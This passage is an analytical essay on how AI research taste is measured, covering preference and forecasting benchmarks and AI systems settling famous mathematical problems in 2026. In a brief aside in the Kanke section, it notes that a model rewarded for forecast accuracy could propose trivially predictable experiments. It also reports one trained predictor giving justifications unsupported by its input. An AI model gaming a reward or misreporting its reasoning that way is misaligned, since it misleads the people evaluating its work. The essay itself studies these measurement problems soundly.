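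What the model learns also depends on whom the researchers ask and what they ask about. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they found those hypotheses less novel. A hypothesis's novelty and feasibility mattered less to them than how probable it seemed. The safety researchers in TASTE, however, tended to favour proposals that AI models rated as more novel and harder to complete. The two groups may have differed because people are more willing to choose novel, difficult work when someone else will do it.

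In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two researchers with PhD-level training and three language models each rate the same 2,000 ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each judge's ratings. The model trained on the first researcher's ratings predicted her preferences 77% of the time and the second researcher's 75% of the time, so most of what it had learned applied to both researchers.

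A model trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted the preferences of the same two people only 54% and 46% of the time, though it predicted those of Gemini 3.7 Flash 91% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the inputs, because the models trained on AI ratings were also given a literature review. Still, AI judges can agree closely with each other while hardly agreeing with people, so a test that replaced the experts with AI judges could give consistent results without measuring the experts' taste.

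Bao and colleagues say that their model captures current taste and will need updating as fields change. They think it is much harder to reproduce how scientists revise their idea of good work. A laboratory that used a model of current experts' taste to reward its AI systems might get many proposals that those experts like but few that would change their minds about what good work is.

### When the experts are wrong

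The limits above come from experts making different mistakes, but shared mistakes are worse because they can rank a better judge below a worse one. Suppose there are 100 pairs of proposals, the experts' shared view is wrong on 20 of them, and each expert independently follows that view 90% of the time. On average, two experts agree on 82 pairs, and a model that always repeats the shared view agrees with an expert on 90. A judge who is right about every pair agrees with an expert on only 74, made up of 72 of the 80 pairs where the shared view is right and 2 of the 20 where it is wrong. She therefore scores lower than both the model and the experts.

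Agreement figures can't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared insight, because both raise agreement equally. A test set by Szegedy's early critics would have marked down the ideas behind his best work, and one set by top chess players would have marked down AlphaZero's sacrifices.

It is sensible to assume that a model that scores near 50% disagrees with experts because its judgment is worse than theirs, since even an insightful judge should agree with them about the easy cases. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve. Once a model agrees with researchers about as often as they agree with each other, a further rise in agreement may mean better judgment or better imitation, and a fall may mean that the model has started to detect things they miss.

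Agreement is therefore most useful for modest purposes, such as screening out proposals that a laboratory's senior researchers would reject. The most informative cases for judging taste are those where a capable model consistently disagrees with these researchers and gives a good reason. Somebody then has to carry out the research to learn who was right.

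## Taste as predicting which research will succeed

Experienced researchers can all be wrong about an idea, and sometimes they find out only when someone tries it. Several research groups have therefore treated taste as a forecasting skill. They ask an AI model which of two ideas will do better and check its answer against the actual results, so a model that disagrees with every expert can still score well.

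The testers still have to decide what counts as success. An idea can outperform the alternatives on every benchmark and still interest nobody, or it can be cited hundreds of times for reasons that have little to do with how well it works.

### Which idea will score higher

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) count an idea as successful if it beats a rival on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. The two ideas might be different ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. A forecaster reads a description of each idea, with the results removed, and picks the winner. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea came out after June 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

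Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of research ideas and let it search older papers for related methods. It then picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% without the training. Other leading models of the time did little better than 52%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the score for random guessing depends on how consistent the guesses are. A model judges every pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the winner both times. Tossing a coin each time would score 25%, while choosing at random once and repeating that choice would score 50%. Suppose an untrained model is right on 52% of pairs, wrong on 28%, and inconsistent on the other 20%. When its two answers agree, it is right 65% of the time (52 ÷ 80). So Wen and colleagues may be too harsh when they say that the untrained models do no better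 than random guessing.

Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be from about 50% to 77%.

The researchers showed almost no sign of skill on these pairs. They agreed with the majority in their group of five 75% of the time, but people guessing at random would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Wen and colleagues also picked out the best-scoring researcher in each of the five topics. Together these five got 60% right, whereas the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would average about 69%.

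Researchers may still have taste despite this result. Both ideas in each pair were good enough to appear in a conference paper, so the test didn't measure how well researchers spot ideas that aren't, which may be much of their skill. Nine minutes is also a short time to compare two methods. Still, a quick vote among a laboratory's experts might not help it much in choosing between two publishable methods.

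The trained system could have learned a shortcut, such as always picking the newer idea, which might work well because authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the shortcut favoured the winner and 69% of the time when it favoured the loser. The system seems to use such features without depending on them.

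A stricter check used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. The system correctly predicted the winner in 21 (64%). That is encouraging, but if the existing method won in 21 pairs, always picking it would have scored just as well.

Even a forecaster with a perfect score on this test would have shown only a small part of taste. The test counts a narrow win as much as a huge one, so that forecaster could recommend one tiny improvement after another. The test also can't compare projects with different aims. The robotics student's simulator would never appear in it, because a simulator and a learning algorithm aren't measured on the same benchmark.

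### Which paper other researchers will cite

Citations allow comparisons between a simulator and an algorithm, and they are closer to fruitfulness, since a citation is at least a sign that somebody noticed the work. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations. Its developers fit a straight line to each paper's running total of citations:

C(t) = a + bt

Here *t* is the time since publication, and the slope *b* of the fitted line is the velocity. Suppose two papers both have 90 citations after 15 months. One had 30 after five months and 60 after ten, so its velocity is 6 citations a month. The other had 5 after five months and 25 after ten, so its velocity is 8.5. The second paper ranks higher because its citations were accelerating.

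The developers hoped that velocity would show how much a paper had helped the rest of its field. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models with reinforcement learning, and summarized each paper's central idea in a paragraph that left out the results. Models then chose between pairs of ideas, and the developers combined the choices into a ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did badly whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or told them to consider only citation velocity. Gemini's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking when the model was given each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

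The developers conclude that these models don't have superhuman taste. They are right not to claim that the models are worse than people, because no people took the test. Every paper in the sample had at least 20 citations, so the models had to rank fairly successful papers against each other, which may be hard for experts too. The developers also doubt the measure, because a paper's velocity may depend more on its authors' prestige or computing budget than on the idea. They found that velocity largely tracks total citations.

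Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got much better results using citations. They define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations over all future years, and taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. Their best model picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, under the same rule about reversing the order. GPT-5.4 scored practically the same, 81.6%, with no special training.

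Tong and colleagues' test is easier because the gaps in citations are wide and two papers from the same field can be about quite different subjects. More importantly, the models read titles and abstracts, and an abstract usually includes the results, so a model may already know that a method doubled accuracy when it judges the paper. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts the reception of finished work, which is only part of knowing what to work on.

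The models can apply what they learned to new cases. The best model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. Training a version only on computer science raised its score on physics from 64% to 71%. Models trained on citations also got better at predicting which of two papers conference reviewers had rated higher. They improved on pairs of papers linked to the same professor too, so they weren't simply recognising work from famous groups.

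All this is consistent with the models having learned what is fashionable. In one example, the trained model predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would collect more citations than one on generating training data, because methods for generating data change quickly. That prediction is sensible, but it is weak evidence of which paper has the better idea.

Tong and colleagues defend their use of citations by appealing to David Hume's view that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste. They treat citations as the verdict of a scientific community. This argument works better for papers that have had time to gather citations. Tong and colleagues accept that some important papers get few citations at first, and their model learned from papers published up to 2024, many of them only a few years old.

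They also used a judge trained on citations to train another model to propose ideas. AI evaluators preferred this model's proposals to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When a model without citation training served as the judge instead, the figure was 73.0%. If 50% means no improvement, about three quarters of the gain did not require training on citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the improvement may partly be in how appealing they sound to AI evaluators.

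### Small specialists that beat larger models

Predicting which research will succeed may be separate from capability, since a weak model can do it better than a strong one. The clearest case comes from Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of methods for language tasks, and used most of them to train Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. Its score rose from between 20% and 25%, about chance, to 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

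GPT-5 is much better at programming and mathematics than Qwen3-8B. If prediction were nothing more than general ability, GPT-5 should have won easily.

But the small model was trained on about ten thousand outcomes from the same set of rankings, and GPT-5 was trained on none of them. The small model's lead may therefore reflect familiarity with those rankings rather than greater knowledge of research. On tasks outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the lead disappeared. The small model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, while the best of the other trained versions reached 49.1%. A judge who chose at random but consistently would get 50%, so none of these scores is good evidence of skill.

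The training was of some use elsewhere too. One version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs, which cover several areas of AI. GPT-4.1 scored well below that without training, but reached 77% after training on pairs of that kind.

When models get the same training, the more capable ones predict better. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the same examples as GPT-4.1, and GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to 54%. Its knowledge of the literature also stops almost three years earlier, so weaker reasoning may not be the only cause. Tong and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, and accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 62% for the smallest to 82% for the largest. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, reached only 58% after the same training, while a slightly smaller Qwen2.5 reached 77%.

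The best evidence that prediction is partly separate from general ability comes from comparing a model before and after training. Tong and colleagues' training raised one small model's accuracy from 58% to 77%, and they report that it preserved the general abilities of the models they trained. The small model then outscored the untrained version of a model more than seven times its size, which scored 70%. So developers can improve this kind of judgment without making a model more capable in general. But training also raised the larger model's accuracy, to 83%, which put it ahead of the small model again.

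A small model that is excellent on familiar rankings and mediocre elsewhere resembles Simon's chess players, whose skill depended on familiar patterns. These experiments show that knowledge of how particular kinds of research tend to turn out is separable from reasoning ability. They don't show that someone could be good at choosing research in an unfamiliar area without being good at reasoning.

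The trained predictors also explain their predictions poorly. GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy when Wen and colleagues trained it to give only the winner, but 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. Mule and colleagues had more success training models to give reasons, and theirs scored about 71%. However, one of these models learned to give very short justifications, such as that an idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

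Wick's view that taste is partly tacit might explain this, or the predictors may be using statistical regularities that have little to do with why a method works. Either way, a laboratory could use such a predictor to sort a long list of ideas, but a researcher who disagreed with it would have no argument to examine.

### What happens when researchers carry out the ideas

Predictors trained on published papers have little data on unpublished failures. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, collected such data by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. The researchers spent about 100 hours on each idea. They could change details of the experiments but not the method.

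Reviewers had already rated the ideas as proposals. A new set of reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
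| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals. After people tried both, the human ideas scored slightly higher, but with 43 projects that difference could easily be chance.

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a project would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but added that they might not. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and noticed other weaknesses, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs.

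Some AI proposals also included human evaluations that proved impractical. One planned to have native speakers of several languages judge a chatbot's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then complained that no people had checked the answers. Researchers made this kind of substitution for six AI ideas, including this one, and for no human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' ratings still fell much further than the human ideas' ratings.

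An idea's rating beforehand barely predicted its rating afterwards, which is a bigger problem for anyone who judges proposals than anything the averages show. Among the human ideas, the correlation was 0.16 for the overall score and 0.02 for effectiveness. Among the AI ideas, it was −0.09 and 0.17. AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards (−0.32), though with so few ideas, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

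Noise in the ratings probably hides some real foresight. If half the variation in the ratings at each stage is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as 0.25 on average, which a study of this size would usually miss. All the ideas were also new ways of writing prompts, so they may have been too similar for anyone to rank. Even so, the results are a reason to worry about tests such as TASTE, which use researchers' opinions of proposals as the correct answers.

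### Agents choosing among their own experiments

A researcher usually chooses among ideas she has thought of herself, so one can also study how readily a model thinks of a good idea. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured how much help models need to arrive at the central idea of a paper they haven't seen. A second model, which knows the paper, helps only by answering multiple-choice questions. Claude Fable 5.1 typically needed about 70 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to 70 yes-or-no questions for which yes and no are equally likely. This measures the ability to produce an idea, but a model could produce a very good idea without recognizing that it was better than its other ideas.

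Kanke's experiment also tests that second ability. Six AI models proposed small follow-ups to recent papers. Before any follow-up was run, the model had to name a number it would measure and a threshold for that number to pass. The model then gave a probability of passing and ranked its five proposals by how worthwhile they were.

Each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one GPU, and a rerun on a fresh machine determined whether the number had passed the threshold. Three AI auditors then rated each experiment's research value from 0 to 3 and ranked the five. To test the auditors, Kanke had another model plant a fault in copies of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the faults and wrongly flagged none of the originals.

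Because all five proposals were run, Kanke could see what the model would have missed by running only its favourite. The model's favourite was also the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model wrote down first would have done about as well, trailing its favourite by only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The model's favourite was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

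So the ranking contained some information, but perhaps none beyond the order in which the models wrote their ideas. They mostly seem to have written the obvious ones first, though the order might reflect taste if they had started with their best. Of the experiments written first, 61% were on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those written fifth. For one paper, all four larger models began with the same check of an argument in its appendix, both alone and in teams. The auditors also tended to favour obvious follow-ups, so part of the 38% may be due to a preference that AI models share.

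The models' forecasts show a similar pattern. Their average Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have got by always predicting the usual pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the original paper and the written plans, did about as well as the copy that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

Passing a threshold is a poor definition of success. Four of the proposals for one paper tested essentially the same claim, and AI reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative results, mostly evidence against the hypothesis.

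Rewarding a model for accurately forecasting its own experiments could lead it to choose less informative ones. An experiment with a 50% chance of passing gives one bit of information on average, while one with a 95% chance gives only about 0.29 bits. But an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on the first and about 0.05 on the second, and lower is better. The model could therefore improve its score by proposing experiments whose results are easy to predict. TasteVal's forecasting test avoids this problem because the models predict the results of experiments that have already been run.

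Kanke also told the models that all five experiments would run, so nothing depended on their rankings. Kanke suggests a next study in which each experiment would use up part of a fixed budget, which might lead the models to choose more carefully.

### The next step in a real research session

Anthropic tested judgment in the middle of real work, using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

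Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's won 64%. Anthropic chose all 129 moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so a 50% win rate doesn't mean that the model's judgment equals the researcher's.

Suppose two equally good researchers each make the right decision 80% of the time, independently of each other. If we look only at moments when the first was wrong, the second will still be right 80% of the time and will seem far better. Under the same assumptions, an AI system with judgment as good as the person's would score 80% on Anthropic's test, and a score of 64% would mean its judgment was worse.

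Anthropic states that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and it ran the test again on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. In those cases, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, and a tenth of researchers' decisions are detours and the rest are strong, Mythos Preview's suggestions would win about 24% of the time overall. They would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the decisions were detours. This calculation is rough, because most decisions are probably neither detours nor especially strong.

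The second set of moments also shows that the judging model doesn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions to people's. It has another weakness, though. It is given what happened after the researcher's decision but has to estimate what would have happened after Claude's suggestion, so unexpected problems can only count against the researcher.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments and any bias in choosing those moments affected every model. The rise suggests that newer models are better at avoiding some of the mistakes researchers make within an investigation. It can't show whether they would have chosen a better investigation, because a researcher had already decided that the problem was worth the time.

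## Mathematics after AI began solving its famous problems

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled a series of famous mathematical problems, some within days of starting. If solving harder problems faster is a sign of better research taste, the systems' taste improved greatly over that period. Whether it actually improved depends on which decisions the systems made themselves.

The first result came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about points in the plane. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. MIRI's *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) names nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, who published remarks on the disproof the same day.

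In July, a counterexample found with Claude Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials passes a simple test at every point, another such map can undo it. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

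| Problem | Who posed it | Who aimed AI at it | Who or what found the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, 1946 | OpenAI, while evaluating a model | OpenAI's model |
| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | Someone using Claude Fable | Claude Fable or its user |
| Navier–Stokes | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | OpenAI, after hearing rumours | OpenAI's agents, though a rival has questioned this |
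| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | OpenAI and, separately, Anthropic | The companies' models |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude |

### Who chose the problems

People posed all five problems, and apparently people also decided to try AI on them. Knowing that these problems were important took little judgment. The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes each carry a $1 million prize, and the Jacobian conjecture was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. According to the announcement that Willison wrote about, OpenAI discovered the unit distance disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, so it was testing the model rather than choosing a research direction.

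*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that before November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easier for it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. That makes it a good test of capability but a poor test of problem selection, since the solver didn't have to find the problem.

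The timing of Alpöge's attempt may be better evidence of taste. Yudkowsky says that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. If taste is knowing which problems people can solve, Alpöge was right when most others were wrong. But he had planned to work on the hypothesis since he was a student, so he probably didn't choose it by comparing its prospects with those of other problems. We would also want to know how many mathematicians spent the autumn using AI to work on famous problems and made no progress.

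OpenAI's results show that a model's success rate can reveal little about its taste when someone else chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues note that the model solved 45% of the problems in an earlier announcement, but only 372 of about 4,000, or 9%, in the October release. This drop isn't evidence that the model's taste got worse, because OpenAI had presumably given it a different set of problems.

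### Who chose the approaches

The models had much more influence over how to attack the problems. OpenAI had said that scientists working with GPT-5 defined the questions and chose the methods. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that by October 2026, most of the company's new mathematical results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In those cases the agent must have chosen most of the method itself.

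Some of its choices departed from what experts had been doing for decades. Leech and colleagues describe one example, which concerns whether equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. To extend this result to fractions, they looked for a certain kind of formula that would pick out the whole numbers from the fractions, but nobody found one. OpenAI's proof extends the result to fractions without using such a formula.

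The unit distance disproof also took a route that people had mostly avoided. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's full output, says that most people who worked on the conjecture tried to prove it because they shared Erdős's belief that it was true. The model applied and extended existing techniques to look for evidence that the conjecture was false. Bloom thinks AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with paths that a person might dismiss as not worth the time.

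This could be better judgment, or just less need for judgment. A mathematician who doubts that a disproof exists has to decide whether to risk a year looking for one. If a model can do the search in a few hours, it can look whether or not the idea seems promising. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know what else the model tried. If it succeeded only after fifty failed approaches, its success came mostly from trying many things. It would look more like taste if the model tried the right approach early on problem after problem.

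The Riemann proof is probably the best evidence that a model can choose well within a problem. Alpöge says he set the direction by trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting. He found the right setting for the real problem, and from there Claude far outpaced him. One step of the argument repeats a construction many times. For a weighted count of the primes among X numbers, Claude suggested about √X repetitions, or about a thousand for a million numbers. Alpöge expects this choice to astonish other mathematicians, though in hindsight he can't see what else the number could have been.

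Wick treats that combination of surprise and inevitability as one sign of good taste in a piece of work. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments. He works for the company that makes Claude and is describing the moments that impressed him, but few other people are in a position to know. His account supports the view that Claude has good taste in ideas once someone has given it a problem and a promising start. Poincaré would have called that taste, but Olah, who counts only the choice of problem, would not.

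### What a fast solution can destroy

On 8 September, as news of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution spread, Terence Tao argued that solving problems this quickly has a downside. Mathematicians pose problems, he said, largely because working on them develops the field. In his view, AI has now made so many problems in some areas easy that people can no longer tell which new ones are promising. Presumably this is because a promising problem used to be one just beyond existing methods, so that solving it required inventing a new method.

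Mathematicians also can't just switch to problems that AI can't solve. Such problems certainly exist, but Tao sees no clear boundary between them and the ones AI can solve. The technology changes too quickly, and he complained that AI companies weren't disclosing their failures or how they had reached their solutions. He concluded that promising problems are now the scarce resource in mathematics. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is mining the supply of good, fruitful problems in a "non-renewable fashion".

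A fast solution could then do harm. Suppose the answer to a problem is worth 2, and the methods, definitions and trained students that would come from ten years of human work on it are worth another 8. A machine finds the answer in a day, with a proof that teaches nobody anything. If everyone then drops the problem, the total gain is 2 instead of 10. But if we judge difficulty by how long people would have taken, the machine scores about 3,650 on the speed-and-difficulty measure, while the people who would have produced all 10 score 1.

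Tao's argument that the fast solution causes a loss depends on his claim that equally good problems are scarce. If there were plenty of them, people could spend their ten years on another one and still produce the methods and the students. Mathematics would then lose nothing and would have the machine's answer as well.

It is hard to say how scarce good problems are. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of the roughly 4,000 problems it received, leaving about 94% without a full solution. Perhaps only a small part of these are fruitful, and the supply may shrink quickly. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, an average of more than four a day.

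Solutions also create new problems. Many results in computer science show that a task is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, so refuting the hypothesis reopened the question of how hard those tasks are. According to the announcement Willison wrote about, the unit distance disproof had already inspired further work by August. If solutions typically lead to new work like this, "non-renewable" is too strong. Tao could reply that AI will solve the new problems just as quickly, before anyone has learned much from them.

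Something similar happened to one of OpenAI's own results. In October its model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had excluded a whole strip of this kind before. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had expected so much progress without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists might normally have spent years trying to lower 7/8 to 3/4, but 45 days later the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that all the zeros in question have real part 1/2.

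### When a rumour is enough

Tao also worried that mathematicians would have a reason to stop sharing their most promising directions. He wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it, before the original project has had time to develop.

In OpenAI's account of its work on Navier–Stokes, reported in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and on 1 September they set the new model to work on the remaining ones. They used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing closely related research with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from their work. Forkast reports that OpenAI's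 Sébastien Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

Whoever is right, the speed-and-difficulty measure is hard to apply to this case. OpenAI had its solution within about a week, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for a year on their results, which covered several related fluid equations. In calendar time, OpenAI was about fifty times as fast. But if 10,000 agents worked for the whole week, they used about 190 years of agent time, compared with at most two years of human time, plus whatever AI help Buckmaster and Alpöge had.

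More importantly, neither figure counts the work of finding out that the problem was ready to be solved. When solving a problem takes years, the person who finds a good direction keeps most of her advantage, because a rival who hears about it still has to do that work. If solving takes only a week, anyone who hears about the direction can gain almost all the value of her judgment. Whoever had the most computing power would then score highest, even if someone else had supplied all the taste.

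Speed is also affecting which problems people choose. Quanta Magazine describes van Doorn, a mathematician with a day job who works on Erdős's problems. In 2025 he thought he was still better at mathematics than AI but might not be for long, so he had to finish his projects then if he wanted them to be his own. This is sensible, but it favours projects he could finish soon over those that would lead to the most further mathematics.

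### What people did with solved problems

The evidence that fast solutions stop people working on a problem is mixed so far. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working after OpenAI's announcement, and on 20 November they announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But they were experts with a year's head start, and one of them worked at an AI company. A doctoral student facing the same announcement might well have changed topic.

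People have kept working on the Riemann hypothesis since it was proved. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt to write the proof out in prose passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". So mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true without knowing why.

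Some mathematicians immediately began working to understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) posted a 164-page guide to it the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day, written with three companies' AI systems. The longer guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A shortened proof had also appeared by 25 November. Work on a problem can evidently keep developing a field after the problem is solved, provided that people still want to understand the answer. This work has little effect on anyone's score for solving harder problems faster, because the problem was already solved on 20 November.

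OpenAI seems to accept that much of the value of its October manuscripts is still to come. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts, including the one on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to turn them into understanding. If the manuscripts are raw data, a solution is only part of what mathematicians wanted from a problem.

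Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, argues that mathematicians have long treated some of their aims as proxies for others. A new theorem used to be evidence of training and understanding, but now that AI can often prove theorems faster and better, he thinks mathematicians have to decide which of these aims they care about. Speed and difficulty are therefore less reliable measures of research taste even in people, since a mathematician who solves a hard problem quickly may have relied on an excellent model instead of her own idea.

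In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a similar distinction about progress in general. She contrasts a checklist model, on which mathematics advances by proving the items on a list of major problems, with one on which progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes. By the checklist model, 2026 was the best year in the history of mathematics, and speed and difficulty are roughly the right things to measure. Tao's argument only makes sense on something closer to her second model, because on the checklist model, solving a listed problem can't leave mathematics worse off.

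### What OpenAI has said about "Bel"

The case for machine taste would be much stronger if an AI system found its own problems. In the passage that theHigherGeometer posted, a critic predicts that OpenAI will claim that an internal model called Bel has done this, but gives no evidence that it has.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October release, attributes the results to an "internal frontier model", which Leech and colleagues call Bel. It doesn't claim that the model has research taste or chose any of the problems. It answers part of Tao's complaint about disclosure by giving the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

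Even if Bel did start from one problem and solve all the related ones, it might be poor at judging which were worth solving. If 30 of 200 related problems turn out to matter to other mathematicians, a system that solves all 200 will have solved those 30, whether or not it could have identified them.

A limit on attempts would make the result more informative. If the system could try only 20 of the 200 problems, a random choice would include about 3 of the important ones. A system that included 10 would have shown skill at choosing problems, especially if the mathematician who built the programme would have included only 8. Evaluators would have to wait to learn which problems mattered, and the system shouldn't see any list of open questions the mathematician had already published.

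The model may already have chosen some of its own problems in the October release. The proof about equations with solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. If the model decided that it needed those results and then proved them, it was choosing problems for a purpose, as mathematicians do. OpenAI may instead have posed those problems separately. The prompts would show which happened, but OpenAI published them for only ten of the proofs.

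### Whether machines will acquire taste

Tao expects people to keep doing the choosing for some time. Willison (2026) recalls that in June Tao described "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up a complex task, with people taking the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. Tao also told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. *Simons Foundation's Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that in his July talk to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao urged the field to ask what its goals and values are as well as how good AI will become. Braverman goes further and thinks AI can't decide what matters to mathematicians.

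Others expect people to lose this role too. Kasirzadeh quotes Logan Graves, a mathematical philosopher, who thinks the era of human mathematicians is ending or already over, and that they will live first like priests and then like monks, but "Not researchers". Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, fears that everything mathematicians do, including their aesthetic judgment, could become a quaint craft no longer needed to advance the field. Both predictions make sense only if machines learn to choose problems well or become so fast that the choice hardly matters.

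A system that can attempt 4,000 problems in a few weeks doesn't need to know which 400 are best, but it still needs a source of problems. People also have to decide which of its answers to read, and choosing those well may become as important as choosing good problems.

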